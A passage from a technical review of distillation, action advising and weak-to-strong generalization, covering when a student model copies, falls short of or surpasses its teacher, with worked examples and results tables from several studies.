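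They leave open whether reverse KL delays rare good behaviour as well as unfamiliar mistakes. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that it does. They looked at tokens that the teacher preferred but the student rarely chose, with a median probability of about 0.0002. Training the student directly on these tokens raised its average mathematics score to 18.3%, compared with 6.9% for ordinary on-policy distillation.

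### When a closer copy is a worse one

A student can become more like its teacher and less like what the teacher was meant to represent. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, call this "teacher hacking". It is hard to detect in practice because there is usually no perfect model to compare the student with. The team therefore used a 3-billion-parameter language model, which they called the oracle, as the standard of correctness. They trained a smaller teacher and an even smaller student on some of the oracle's answers, then distilled the teacher into the student. Throughout training, they measured the student's distance from both the teacher and the oracle on prompts it hadn't trained on.

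In the first experiment, the teacher wrote one answer to each prompt, and the student trained on those same answers 50 times. The student kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a student would match the teacher on familiar prompts and stop improving on new ones.

The problem disappeared when the student trained on fresh answers each time, whether the teacher or the student wrote them, so on-policy training isn't necessary to avoid it. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the data. When they kept the number of answers the same but drew them from fewer prompts, the student got just as close to the teacher but ended up further from the oracle. Collecting two or three answers to every prompt reduced the problem. It didn't appear when the student made one to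 three passes through the fixed data.

The experiments show that variety matters, but they don't establish exactly why. A small, repeated sample may exaggerate some of the teacher's quirks, which the student then learns instead of more general patterns. Even with fresh data, a student that copies the teacher perfectly is no closer to the oracle than the teacher is.

Czarnecki and colleagues observed a similar rise and fall in their mazes, but the cause was simpler. They made a teacher choose wrongly in a quarter of the states it visited. Students that copied it had plenty of data. They improved at first because most of the teacher's moves were good, then got worse only because they learned its mistakes too.

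### Perfect agreement on repetitive text

A Thinking Machines Lab post calls reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low value always means the student's behaviour is probable under the teacher. One of the post's examples suggests a gap in this guarantee. The student was asked a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher's feedback penalised the tokens that began this approach but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from what the student had already written.

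The teacher judges each token as a continuation of the student's text, so the student can influence the probabilities the teacher assigns. Yu and colleagues found an extreme case, which they call "degenerate agreement". One student wrote "You are a helpful assistant" over and over. The response was useless, but after enough repetitions the student and teacher agreed on the most likely next token 100% of the time, and the median KL divergence between them was 0.0004, which is almost a perfect match.

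Luo and colleagues had already shown that on-policy distillation can reinforce repetition. Yu and colleagues measured how the teacher contributes. During training, the share of responses with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. In a controlled test, repeating a passage sixteen times reduced the divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63. When they gave the teacher the beginning of a student's loop and had it generate its most probable tokens, it continued the loop in 93% of cases. So a teacher that wouldn't start a loop itself may still assign high probability to more repetition once the student has started one.

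Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, point out that an early error in reasoning can have the same effect as a loop, because the teacher may go along with the error instead of correcting it. They found long stretches of close agreement in more than 60% of the student responses they examined. Agreement can also mean that the student is reasoning well, so they looked for agreement that persisted late in a response, and ended the response when they found it. This cut the length of responses by 60% and raised average accuracy from 30.3% to 31.1%.

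Yu and colleagues instead asked which tokens were worth training on. When they trained on only the 60% of positions where student and teacher agreed most, the student scored 7.2%, hardly better than the 6.9% from ordinary on-policy distillation. When they trained on only the 20% where the two disagreed most, it scored 14.6%. Their full method also limits the largest penalties and shows the student the tokens the teacher prefers. It raised the score to 20.2% and reduced the average response length from 22,395 tokens to 7,294.

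Both remedies rely on the teacher's probabilities, and neither checks whether the student's answer is right. An outcome reward would be zero for output that looped without reaching an answer, even if the teacher gave a high probability to the next repetition.

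## Action advice: recommendations alongside a reward for outcomes

In *action advising*, an agent learns from an advisor and from outcomes at the same time. The advisor suggests actions at certain moments while the agent practises, but the agent is rewarded only for outcomes. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) gave the method its usual form, in which the advisor can make only a fixed number of suggestions. They hoped to use it with human students too, who have limited patience, and they suspected that too much advice could hold back an agent that differs from its advisor.

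The agent carries out the suggested action, observes the reward and updates its estimate of the action's value, just as it would after choosing the action itself. Advice therefore affects learning in the same way as exploration that happens to find a good action. Agents that began with high estimates for untried actions were slow to repeat advised actions because they kept trying new ones. Torrey and Taylor therefore started their agents with low estimates.

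### When to give advice

Torrey and Taylor compared four ways to spend the budget:

- *Early advising* uses it all at the start of training.
- *Importance advising* saves it for states where the choice of action matters.
- *Mistake correcting* has the agent announce its intended action, and the advisor responds only if it disagrees and the state is important.
- *Predictive advising* is similar, but the advisor guesses the intended action from the agent's past behaviour.

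The advisor measures the importance of a state by the gap between its highest and lowest estimates of an action's value there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In the two-step example, an advisor that knew the payoffs would give the position after right an importance of 8 and the position after left an importance of 1.

In the video game Pac-Man, 1,000 suggestions were enough to speed up learning over hundreds of games, although one well-played game has about 2,000 moves. Mistake correcting generally worked best. Predictive advising worked nearly as well when the advisor guessed the agent's moves correctly about 80% of the time. In a task of driving a car up a hill, the guesses were right only about half the time, and predictive advising was usually no better than early advising.

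Some of the Pac-Man agents used a description of the game that let them average about 3,800 points, while others used one that limited them to about 2,600. Advisors with the weaker description still helped agents with the stronger one when they corrected the agents' actual or predicted mistakes, and the agents went on to outscore their advisors.

Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also used Pac-Man. They found that how good an advisor is depends on how much its scores vary relative to their average, as well as on the average itself.

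Later work tried to get more out of each suggestion. An agent that plays from screen images rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so it can't look up earlier advice. In *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021) gave the agent a second neural network that learned to imitate the advisor's suggestions. To check whether a state is familiar, the agent runs the image through this network several times, with different random parts of the network switched off each time. If the outputs vary little, the agent reuses the imitated advice. This significantly improved learning in three Atari games, even with early advising.

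*Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021), a follow-up by the same researchers, also used the network's uncertainty to decide when to ask for advice, and made the agent reuse advice less often as training went on. The method matched or beat its main competitors in five games. Both versions contain an imitator, but it only influences which actions the agent tries.

### Why advice sets no ceiling

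Outcomes still determine which actions the agent keeps choosing. Suppose the advisor in the two-step example uses its whole budget recommending left and x. The agent learns that this route gives a reward of 5. If it later tries right and then y, it gets 10, raises its estimates for both actions and prefers them from then on.

The agent may take a long time to discover this, though. Suppose it acts at random 10% of the time and otherwise takes the action it values most, which is left at the start and x after going right. It goes right in 1 episode out of 30 and, once it has gone right, chooses y 1 time in 20, so it finds the payoff of 10 about once in 600 episodes.

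Zhan and Taylor (2015), in *Online Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning Domains*, proved that a finite amount of advice doesn't stop two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, from converging to the best policy when the usual conditions for convergence hold. In the simplest setting, the main condition is that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A finite number of suggestions can't prevent this, even if they are all bad. They tested the claim in Pac-Man with 1,000 suggestions from different advisors:

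| Advisor | Score at the end of training | Total score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends near-optimal actions | 3,747 | 341,791 |
| None | 3,767 | 318,073 |
| Recommends random actions | 3,650 | 313,151 |
| Recommends the worst action | 3,775 | 307,926 |

Good advice increased the total and bad advice reduced it, but the final scores were similar. Their standard deviations were between 130 and 190, larger than most of the differences between the scores.

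By the same argument, good advice can't improve the agent's eventual performance. But the proofs assume unlimited training, and they cover lookup tables and simple linear estimates, not neural networks. When rewards are rare and training time is limited, help from an advisor can determine whether an agent learns a task at all.

### A bonus for agreement

A designer could instead add a bonus *c* to the outcome reward every time the agent's action matches the recommendation. A large enough bonus brings the ceiling back. In the two-step example, the total rewards are as follows:

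| Agent's choices | Payoff | Total when *c* = 2 | Total when *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, x | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| left, y | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| middle, x | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| middle, y | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| right, x | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| right, y | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The advisor's route earns 5 + 2*c*, and the best route earns 10 with no bonus, so the two are equal when *c* is 2.5. Below this threshold, the optimal policy takes the best route, and above it, the optimal policy takes the advisor's route, which pays only 5 before the bonus. More exploration doesn't change which policy is optimal.

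In general, a route that earns *g* more outcome reward than the advisor's but misses *m* recommendations is worth taking only if the bonus *c* is less than *g*/*m*. To set a safe bonus, the designer would therefore need to know how much better than the advisor the agent could do, which is usually unknown.

*Potential-based advice*, a method from 2003, avoids the problem with a bonus whose effects cancel out. The designer chooses a function $\Phi(s,a)$, called a potential, that is high for recommended actions. At each step the agent receives an extra reward of

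$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. Added up over the rest of an episode with the usual discounting, the extra rewards come to $-\Phi(s,a)$, because every later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. To cancel what remains, the agent adds $\Phi(s,a)$ back to its value estimates when it compares actions.

Suppose Φ is 3 for recommended actions and 0 for all others, with no discounting. After left, the best action is y, with a payoff of 6. The extra rewards lower the value of left to 3, and adding the potential back restores it to 6. Middle and right keep their values of 7 and 10, so right is still the best choice. The advice matters mainly at the beginning, when all the learned values are 0 and adding the potential makes the agent try left and x first. As the agent learns the payoffs, its estimates move towards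 6, 7 and 10.

### Feedback as evidence

The advisor's opinion can also count as evidence about which action is best, instead of as a reward. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, had a simulated person label the agent's actions "right" or "wrong". Let *C* be the probability that a label is correct, and Δ the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the labels are independent, the probability that the action is optimal is

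$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With a *C* of 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8 and two give 0.94. The agent separately estimates from its own experience how likely each action is to be the best. It multiplies the two probabilities for each action, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the agent has chosen right in the two-step example. The advisor has twice labelled x "right" there, but the agent is 99% sure from the payoffs that y is better. The products are about 0.009 for x and 0.058 for y, so the agent chooses y 86% of the time.

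In a small version of Pac-Man with frequent and correct labels, Griffith and colleagues' agents achieved 77% of the possible improvement over an agent without feedback. Agents that received the labels as extra rewards achieved 54%. In Frogger, a game about crossing a road, the figures were 45% and 11%. When only half the actions received labels and a fifth of the labels were wrong, the advantage remained in Frogger but not in Pac-Man.

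The formula assumes that mistakes are random, so it gives too much weight to an advisor who repeats the same mistake. Twenty "right" labels for x would imply odds of about a trillion to one in favour of x. As long as such an advisor keeps giving feedback, the agent's own experience may never outweigh it.

### Advice that fades

*Kickstarting*, from Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combines an outcome reward with policy distillation. The student acts in the environment and minimises

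$$\ell_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_k\, H(\pi_T, \pi_S)$$

The first term is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. The second is the cross-entropy between the teacher's and student's probabilities, which differs from forward KL only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student. The weight $\lambda_k$ falls towards zero during training.

A single choice shows why the weight has to fall to zero. Suppose the teacher always recommends an action worth 5, while another action is worth 10. If the student takes the recommended action with probability *p*, it maximises $5p + 10(1-p) + \lambda \log p$, where λ is the weight, and the best *p* is λ/5, up to a maximum of 1. A weight of 1 makes the student follow the bad advice 20% of the time, and a weight of 5 or more makes it always follow the advice. Unlike the fixed bonus, this term has no safe range, because any weight above zero makes the student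 take the worse action at least some of the time.

Schmitt and colleagues tested different weights on 30 tasks in a 3D game world, using a small network as the teacher and a large one as the student. A score of 100 corresponds to human performance.

| Network and training | Final score |
|---|---|
| Small teacher | 39.7 |
| Large network without a teacher | 51.9 |
| Large student, weight fixed at 1 | 41.2 |
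| Large student, weight fixed at 2 | 40.8 |
| Large student, weight falling from 1 to 0 in the first fifth of training | 60.8 |
| Large student, weight falling from 2 to 0 in the first two fifths | 50.3 |
| Large student, weight adjusted automatically | 56.9 |

With a fixed weight, the student did only slightly better than its teacher and scored about 11 points below what the same network achieved alone. The student did best when the teacher's influence was removed quickly. When a strong influence lasted too long, the student did slightly worse than with no teacher.

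In another experiment, the student had a specialist teacher for each task. One task was laser tag against a single opponent, where rewards were so rare that neither its specialist nor a network trained without teachers learned to play. The student learned with help from the specialist for a version with three opponents. The automatic adjustment soon reduced the failed specialist's weight to zero.

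An agent can also decide when to stop following an expert. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) gives an agent recordings of the states an expert passed through, but not of the expert's actions. The agent infers the actions, then keeps estimating whether the expert's experience or its own is the better guide. It outperformed suboptimal experts, and its returns were up to 130% higher than those of a standard algorithm without an expert.

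### When the advisor sees more than the agent

Advice can do harm even when the advisor's own decisions are perfect, because the agent may not observe everything the recommendation depends on. The copying argument assumed that it does. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term *imitation gap* for the resulting difference between the advisor's policy and the one the agent learns by imitation.

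A game called Poisoned Doors illustrates the gap. Suppose there are four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a code, which is the same in every episode. The other three open without a code. One of them, chosen at random in each episode, gives a reward of 2, and the other two give −2. The advisor is told which door gives 2 and always recommends it. The agent isn't told, so its best policy is to learn the code and get 1 every time.

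An agent that copies the advisor sees a recommendation for each unlocked door in a third of the episodes. Weihs and colleagues prove that, in any situation, perfect imitation leads to the average of the advisor's policies over all the states that look the same to the agent. Here the agent picks an unlocked door at random, for an expected payoff of

$$\frac{2 - 2 - 2}{3} \approx -0.67$$

With *N* doors, the payoff is $-2(N-3)/(N-1)$, which approaches −2 as *N* grows. An exact-match reward is no better, because each unlocked door matches the recommendation a third of the time and starting on the code never does. If the agent receives both the payoff and a bonus *c* for agreement, guessing is more rewarding than the code when *c* is above 5.

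An agent trained by reinforcement learning without advice would never prefer guessing to a payoff of 0, but it would have to find the code by trial and error. Starting with imitation and then switching to a reward for outcomes makes the code harder to find, because the agent first has to unlearn opening the other doors.

Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, decides state by state how much to imitate. It trains an auxiliary policy to do nothing but copy the advisor, using only what the agent can see. Where this copy is poor, the advisor is probably relying on hidden information. The weight on imitation in state *s* is

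$$w(s) = e^{-\alpha\, d(s)}$$

where *d* is the KL divergence between the advisor's policy and the copy, and α sets how quickly the weight falls. The agent's loss is *w* times the imitation loss plus 1 − *w* times the reinforcement learning loss.

If the advisor always recommends one action and the copy gives it a probability of *p*, the weight is $p^\alpha$. With an α of 4, the weight is about 0.01 at the start of Poisoned Doors, where *p* is 1/3, so the agent learns almost entirely from outcomes. In a state where *p* is 0.95, the weight is 0.81 and the agent mostly imitates.

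In the researchers' tests on Poisoned Doors, imitation averaged −0.59, reinforcement learning 0, and the best of the usual combinations −0.17. ADVISOR reached 1, the highest possible score without knowing the winning door. The weighting can't supply the code, so the advisor presumably helped with it once the agent had chosen the locked door. The code never changes, so advice about it is easy to copy.

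ADVISOR also helped in a more realistic task, in which an agent had to reach a given point in a simulated building. Agents trained with ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2% of attempts, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. When the agent had to find an object instead, ADVISOR learned faster, but reinforcement learning ended with a slightly higher success rate, 31.6% against 29.9%.

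The weight measures whether the agent can reproduce the advice, not whether the advice is good. It protected agents from an advisor that recommended random actions near the goal, because the agents couldn't predict those recommendations. But in the two-step example, the advisor's recommendations are perfectly predictable, so the weight would approach 1 in every state and ADVISOR would train the agent to settle for 5.

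### Closing the gap

Another approach changes what the advisor relies on. Messikommer and colleagues trained their student drone and its teacher together. The teacher's reward was the task reward minus the KL divergence between its policy and the student's. In their maze with lava, this penalty led the teacher to give up a shortcut that the student couldn't recognise. The teacher instead took a longer route around the maze, which the student could copy.

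Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, object that this method's results depend heavily on the size of the penalty. Their alternative keeps the task reward unchanged and limits the information the teacher can use. Mammadov (2026) first described this approach in *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning*. Two encoders translate the teacher's and student's observations into a shared representation. The encoders learn to produce matching outputs for observations of the same moment and different outputs for observations of different moments, which tends to remove information that only the teacher or only the student can see. The teacher then learns from the task reward using only this representation.

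The encoders must stay fixed during this step, because training would otherwise fill the representation with private information that helps the teacher but not the student. The imitation gap is zero if, given what the student sees, the teacher's extra observations don't affect its action. In Poisoned Doors, such a teacher couldn't tell the unlocked doors apart. It would earn at most 1 instead of 2, but the student could learn to earn 1 as well.

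The same problem affects language models that work with images. *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies on-policy distillation in which the teacher sees an enlarged crop of the relevant part of an image, while the student sees the whole image. The relevant part typically takes up 1.1% of the student's visual input and 68% of the teacher's. Seeing the crop raises the original model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 50.6% to 77.2%.

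The distilled students learned to answer confidently without seeing the evidence. Small models trained with four published methods answered "yes" to false claims about images 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original model. The original model used its zoom tool on every question, while the students used it on between 7% and 59%. The teacher already had the cropped image, so it never showed the students how to search for it.

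Dai and colleagues split the student's distillation loss into two parts. Let *T* be the teacher's policy, $\bar{T}$ its average over the cases the student can't tell apart, and *p* the student's policy. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,\bar{T}) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar{T}\,\|\,p)$$

Training can reduce the second part to zero but can't affect the first unless the student gets more information. With four doors, the first part is log 3, or about 1.10.

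Their method, LEAP, trains the student to get that information by zooming in. It rewards the student for choosing a region that overlaps the teacher's crop, and uses the student's own wrong answers to teach it which questions need a closer look. It uses the teacher's probabilities only to train the answer. On six benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with LEAP scored an average of 5.49 points higher than with an earlier distillation method. The model also accepted fewer false claims than the four earlier students and still used the zoom tool on 87% of questions. The approach works because the teacher's crop comes from an image the student already has, whereas the agent in Poisoned Doors has nothing to zoom in on.

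## How agreement can produce an agent better than its advisor

An agent that receives action advice can outperform its advisor because it also learns from outcomes. An agent rewarded only for agreement can sometimes do so too, but only if a premise of the copying argument fails, most simply because the advisor is inconsistent.

Suppose that in every state the advisor recommends the right action 60% of the time and each of two wrong actions 20% of the time. A myopic agent with an exact-match reward learns to always take the most frequent recommendation, so it is right every time. Behaviour cloning and on-policy distillation would instead copy the advisor's proportions and produce an agent that is right 60% of the time, like the advisor.

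The gap widens on longer tasks. If a task needs ten right actions in a row, the advisor completes it about 6 times in 1,000, and the agent with the exact-match reward completes it every time.

Now suppose that in a tenth of states the advisor recommends a particular wrong action 60% of the time and the right one only 20%. The agent learns to take the wrong action every time in those states. It is still right in 90% of states, while the advisor is right 56% of the time. But if one of the ten steps falls in such a state, the agent always fails the task, while the advisor still completes it about twice in 1,000 attempts.

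Training an agent to agree with an advisor therefore averages out the advisor's random errors but preserves the systematic ones. For example, an agent trained to agree with a doctor who occasionally misreads charts when tired could avoid those mistakes, but if the doctor learned an outdated guideline, the agent will apply it every time.

Here, the premise that the advisor has one fixed recommendation per state is false. The agent's extra competence comes from the advisor, who already recommended the right action more often than any other, but not every time. The right action doesn't need a majority of the recommendations. With 100 possible actions, an advisor who recommends the right one 2% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the others would still produce a perfect agent, given enough recommendations.

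### Outplaying every player in the data

The same averaging works across many advisors, where it amounts to a majority vote. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) studies models that outperform every expert whose data they learned from. It first proves that a model can't do this by choosing each action exactly as often as the experts do, because its average reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's.

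The model can do better if it samples at a low temperature, which concentrates its choices on the most probable action. Suppose two chess players each know the right move in half of all positions, with no overlap, and guess among four moves in the rest. Each is right 62.5% of the time. In any position, the right move makes up 62.5% of their combined choices on average, and each wrong move makes up 12.5%. A model that copies these proportions is also right 62.5% of the time, but one that always picks the most probable move is right every time. Lowering the temperature after cloning therefore has the same effect as training with an exact-match reward.

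Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small language models to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. Each model saw only games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a rating of around 1,500. For the first of these models, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised the share of moves that matched a chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points per move, with much larger gains in a few positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but sometimes blunder, each in their own way.

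After about 15 moves, nearly every chess position is new, so the model has at most one player's move to learn from in each. It can't learn which move most players would choose by counting their moves in that position, so it has to generalise from positions it represents as similar. The same is true of most situations a language model faces.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' mistakes are less varied, so a vote removes fewer of them. In common positions, the moves in this model's data were less varied than those in the other two datasets. But all three results would also make sense if models of this size, playing without seeing the board, couldn't get far beyond 1,500.

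Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions no expert could devise. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls removing errors "skill denoising" and distinguishes it from "skill selection", which draws on different experts for different subjects, and "skill generalization", which goes beyond what any expert demonstrated. An agent that goes beyond its advisors' knowledge needs another source of competence, which for language models is usually pre-training.

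### A strong student with a weak supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a large language model could learn from a much smaller one without sinking to its level. They were at OpenAI and wanted to know how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model supervising a large one was a substitute they could test at the time. The experiment had three steps:

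1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor answer new questions, and fine-tune a large model, the student, on its answers.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out what it can do with perfect supervision.

They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\frac{\text{student's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{score with correct answers} - \text{supervisor's score}}$$

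The gap is the difference in accuracy between the supervisor and a student trained on correct answers. A student that copies the supervisor perfectly recovers 0% of it, and one that does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers recovers 100%. In a test on images, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that got 56.6% right. A stronger model got 74.9% right when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's, so it recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or 41.5%.

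The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the results varied by task:

| Task | Gap recovered | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Falls |
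| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Stays low |

The students were fine-tuned rather than rewarded for agreement, but their target was still the supervisor's answer. Burns and colleagues attributed the gains to what the students had learned in pre-training. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some representation of whether code does what the user asked. On this view, the supervisor's labels only have to indicate which task is wanted, rather than teach the student how to do it.

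Two premises of the copying argument fail here. The students trained briefly on limited data, so they didn't match the supervisor as closely as they could have. They also seemed to have trouble reproducing another model's errors, and larger students copied fewer of them than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues noted that with unlimited data, plain fine-tuning should produce a perfect copy and recover none of the gap.

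Their training curves showed movement in that direction. On the chatbot task, when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on this task and 15 more on the language questions. But finding that moment required correct answers, which a real supervisor of a more capable system might not have.

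Burns and colleagues got better results on the language questions by adding a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap typically recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. This objective no longer depended only on agreement, so another premise of the copying argument failed.

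These experiments may make the problem look easier than it will be. The students' pre-training data included much human writing on similar questions, and nobody had trained them to predict a small model's mistakes. A future model trained on human text could be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so at copying them.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the role of prior knowledge. They took 471 saved versions of two language models with about 7 billion parameters, Pythia and OLMo, from different points in pre-training, and trained each on labels from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor that judged which replies were more helpful or harmless. The earliest versions failed to beat the supervisor, but later ones beat it and improved with further pre-training until they levelled off. A model's general pre-training loss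 predicted its success less well than how easily a simple classifier could read the right answer from its internal activations.

An advantage can also arise without pre-training. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student can beat its teacher in linear regression even if both have the same form and training procedure, with no early stopping. The teacher learns from noisy data and then labels *m* new examples for the student. When *m* is smaller than the number of parameters, many students would fit these labels perfectly, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest parameters. For some values of *m*, this choice discards more of the teacher's noise than of its useful signal.

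With too few labels, the student misses much of the teacher's skill, and with too many, it also learns the teacher's noise. The premise that training reaches maximum agreement fails, because a student can agree perfectly with the teacher on the training examples and still disagree elsewhere. The student's extra competence comes from the learning rule's bias toward small parameters, which suits only some tasks. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a similar pattern in language models. Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found that adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger.

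### Which errors the student inherits

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce very different students. Burns and colleagues showed this with simple classifiers that answered science questions using features from a language model. They first gave the supervisor only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's errors, and it hardly improved on the supervisor. They then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped enough at random to give the same accuracy, and the student did far better than its labels. When they added random flips to a supervisor's own labels, the student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, recovering roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips.

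Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a simple kind of student, one that finds the closest match to its labels among the functions it can represent. They split the supervisor's error into $e_{\text{in}}$, the part the student can represent, and $e_{\text{out}}$, the part it can't. With unlimited data, the mean squared errors are

$$\text{supervisor} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student} = A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2$$

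where *A* is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. The student beats the supervisor if $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$ is larger than *A*.

Suppose *A* is 2 and the advisor's error is 5, made up of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1. If the agent can represent only the smaller part, its error is 3. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 6, worse than the advisor's. So an agent that can't represent the advisor's policy may do better or worse than the advisor, depending on what it can represent. It gains most from features that suit the task but can't represent the advisor's mistakes.

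The formula also shows that a student doesn't always inherit its supervisor's systematic errors. Even if the supervisor makes the same mistake every time, a student that can't represent the mistake won't reproduce it. The student keeps only errors that are both consistent and easy for it to learn.

Early stopping can filter errors too, because a student may learn the correct pattern before it learns the teacher's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in one simplified setting, the student at some point in training gives the true label for every training example, including those the teacher mislabelled. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the teacher errs only because of its limited size. Its errors are therefore systematic, but a larger student can still outperform it if training stops early.

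The benefit may not last. In simulations by Yao and colleagues, well-prepared students quickly overtook the supervisor, levelled off and then slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's level of error. Their theoretical guarantee stops improving at a point that depends on the square of the supervisor's bias. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression. The student can filter out the supervisor's random variation, but what the supervisor is structurally unable to learn limits the student's performance, and the student discards useful information to agree with the supervisor. In the earlier experiment with shortened lists, a mistake also appeared late in training.

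Some errors come from a mismatch between the teacher's and student's data. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) give the example of telling cows from camels. Most cows in photographs stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, so a weak teacher may rely partly on the background. If the proportion of unusual backgrounds is the same in the teacher's and student's data, their theory predicts that the student will outperform the teacher, given enough labels. If the proportions differ, the student may not do so even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference between them grows.

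To fix this, they retrained the student on only the examples it was most confident about, which consistently improved results across ten teacher–student pairs. *Trust Functions* (2026) also selects among the labels, but it uses the weak teacher's internal activations to predict which ones are correct.

Several supervisors can help if their errors differ. However, Li and Cai prove that disagreements between supervisors can't reveal an error they all share, even with unlimited unlabelled data. In one of their examples, training on a certain supervisor's labels either lowers the squared error by 3 or raises it by 1, and the two cases look identical without some correct answers to check against. We therefore can't tell from high agreement alone whether a student has overtaken its supervisor or learned its mistakes. That requires at least a few correct answers.

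### Going further in the teacher's direction

Reward extrapolation, introduced earlier, takes a more deliberate route past the teacher. Let λ be the weight that Yang and colleagues put on resembling the teacher, and let the base be their reference model, here the original model that reinforcement learning turned into the teacher. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_T(a \mid s)^{\lambda}\; \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)^{1-\lambda}$$

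When λ is 1, this is the teacher's policy, as in ordinary on-policy distillation. When λ is between 0 and 1, the student ends up between the base and the teacher. When λ is above 1, it goes past the teacher in the direction that reinforcement learning moved the base.

Suppose there are two actions, and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the right one from 0.5 to 0.8. With a λ of 1.25, the formula gives about 0.90 for the right action and 0.16 for the wrong one. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 after reinforcement learning.

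But extrapolation also amplifies harmful changes. If reinforcement learning raised the probability of a wrong action from 0.05 to 0.2, extrapolation raises it further, to 0.27. The teacher in the earlier example also made the mistake 20% of the time, but the student made it less often because reinforcement learning had made the mistake rarer.

Extrapolation differs from a majority vote, which strengthens whatever the advisor does most often. The two coincide when the base has no preference between actions. This is the case in the first example, where extrapolation has the same effect as sampling from the advisor at a temperature of 0.8. In the second example, a vote would have removed the mistake.

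The table shows average scores when Yang and colleagues distilled one specialist at a time back into the original model, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The last two rows are for specialists trained longer with reinforcement learning.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Ordinary distillation | Extrapolation (λ = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Programming | 61.2 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
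| Mathematics, longer training | 51.9 | 51.7 | 52.2 |
| Programming, longer training | 63.1 | 62.9 | 64.3 |

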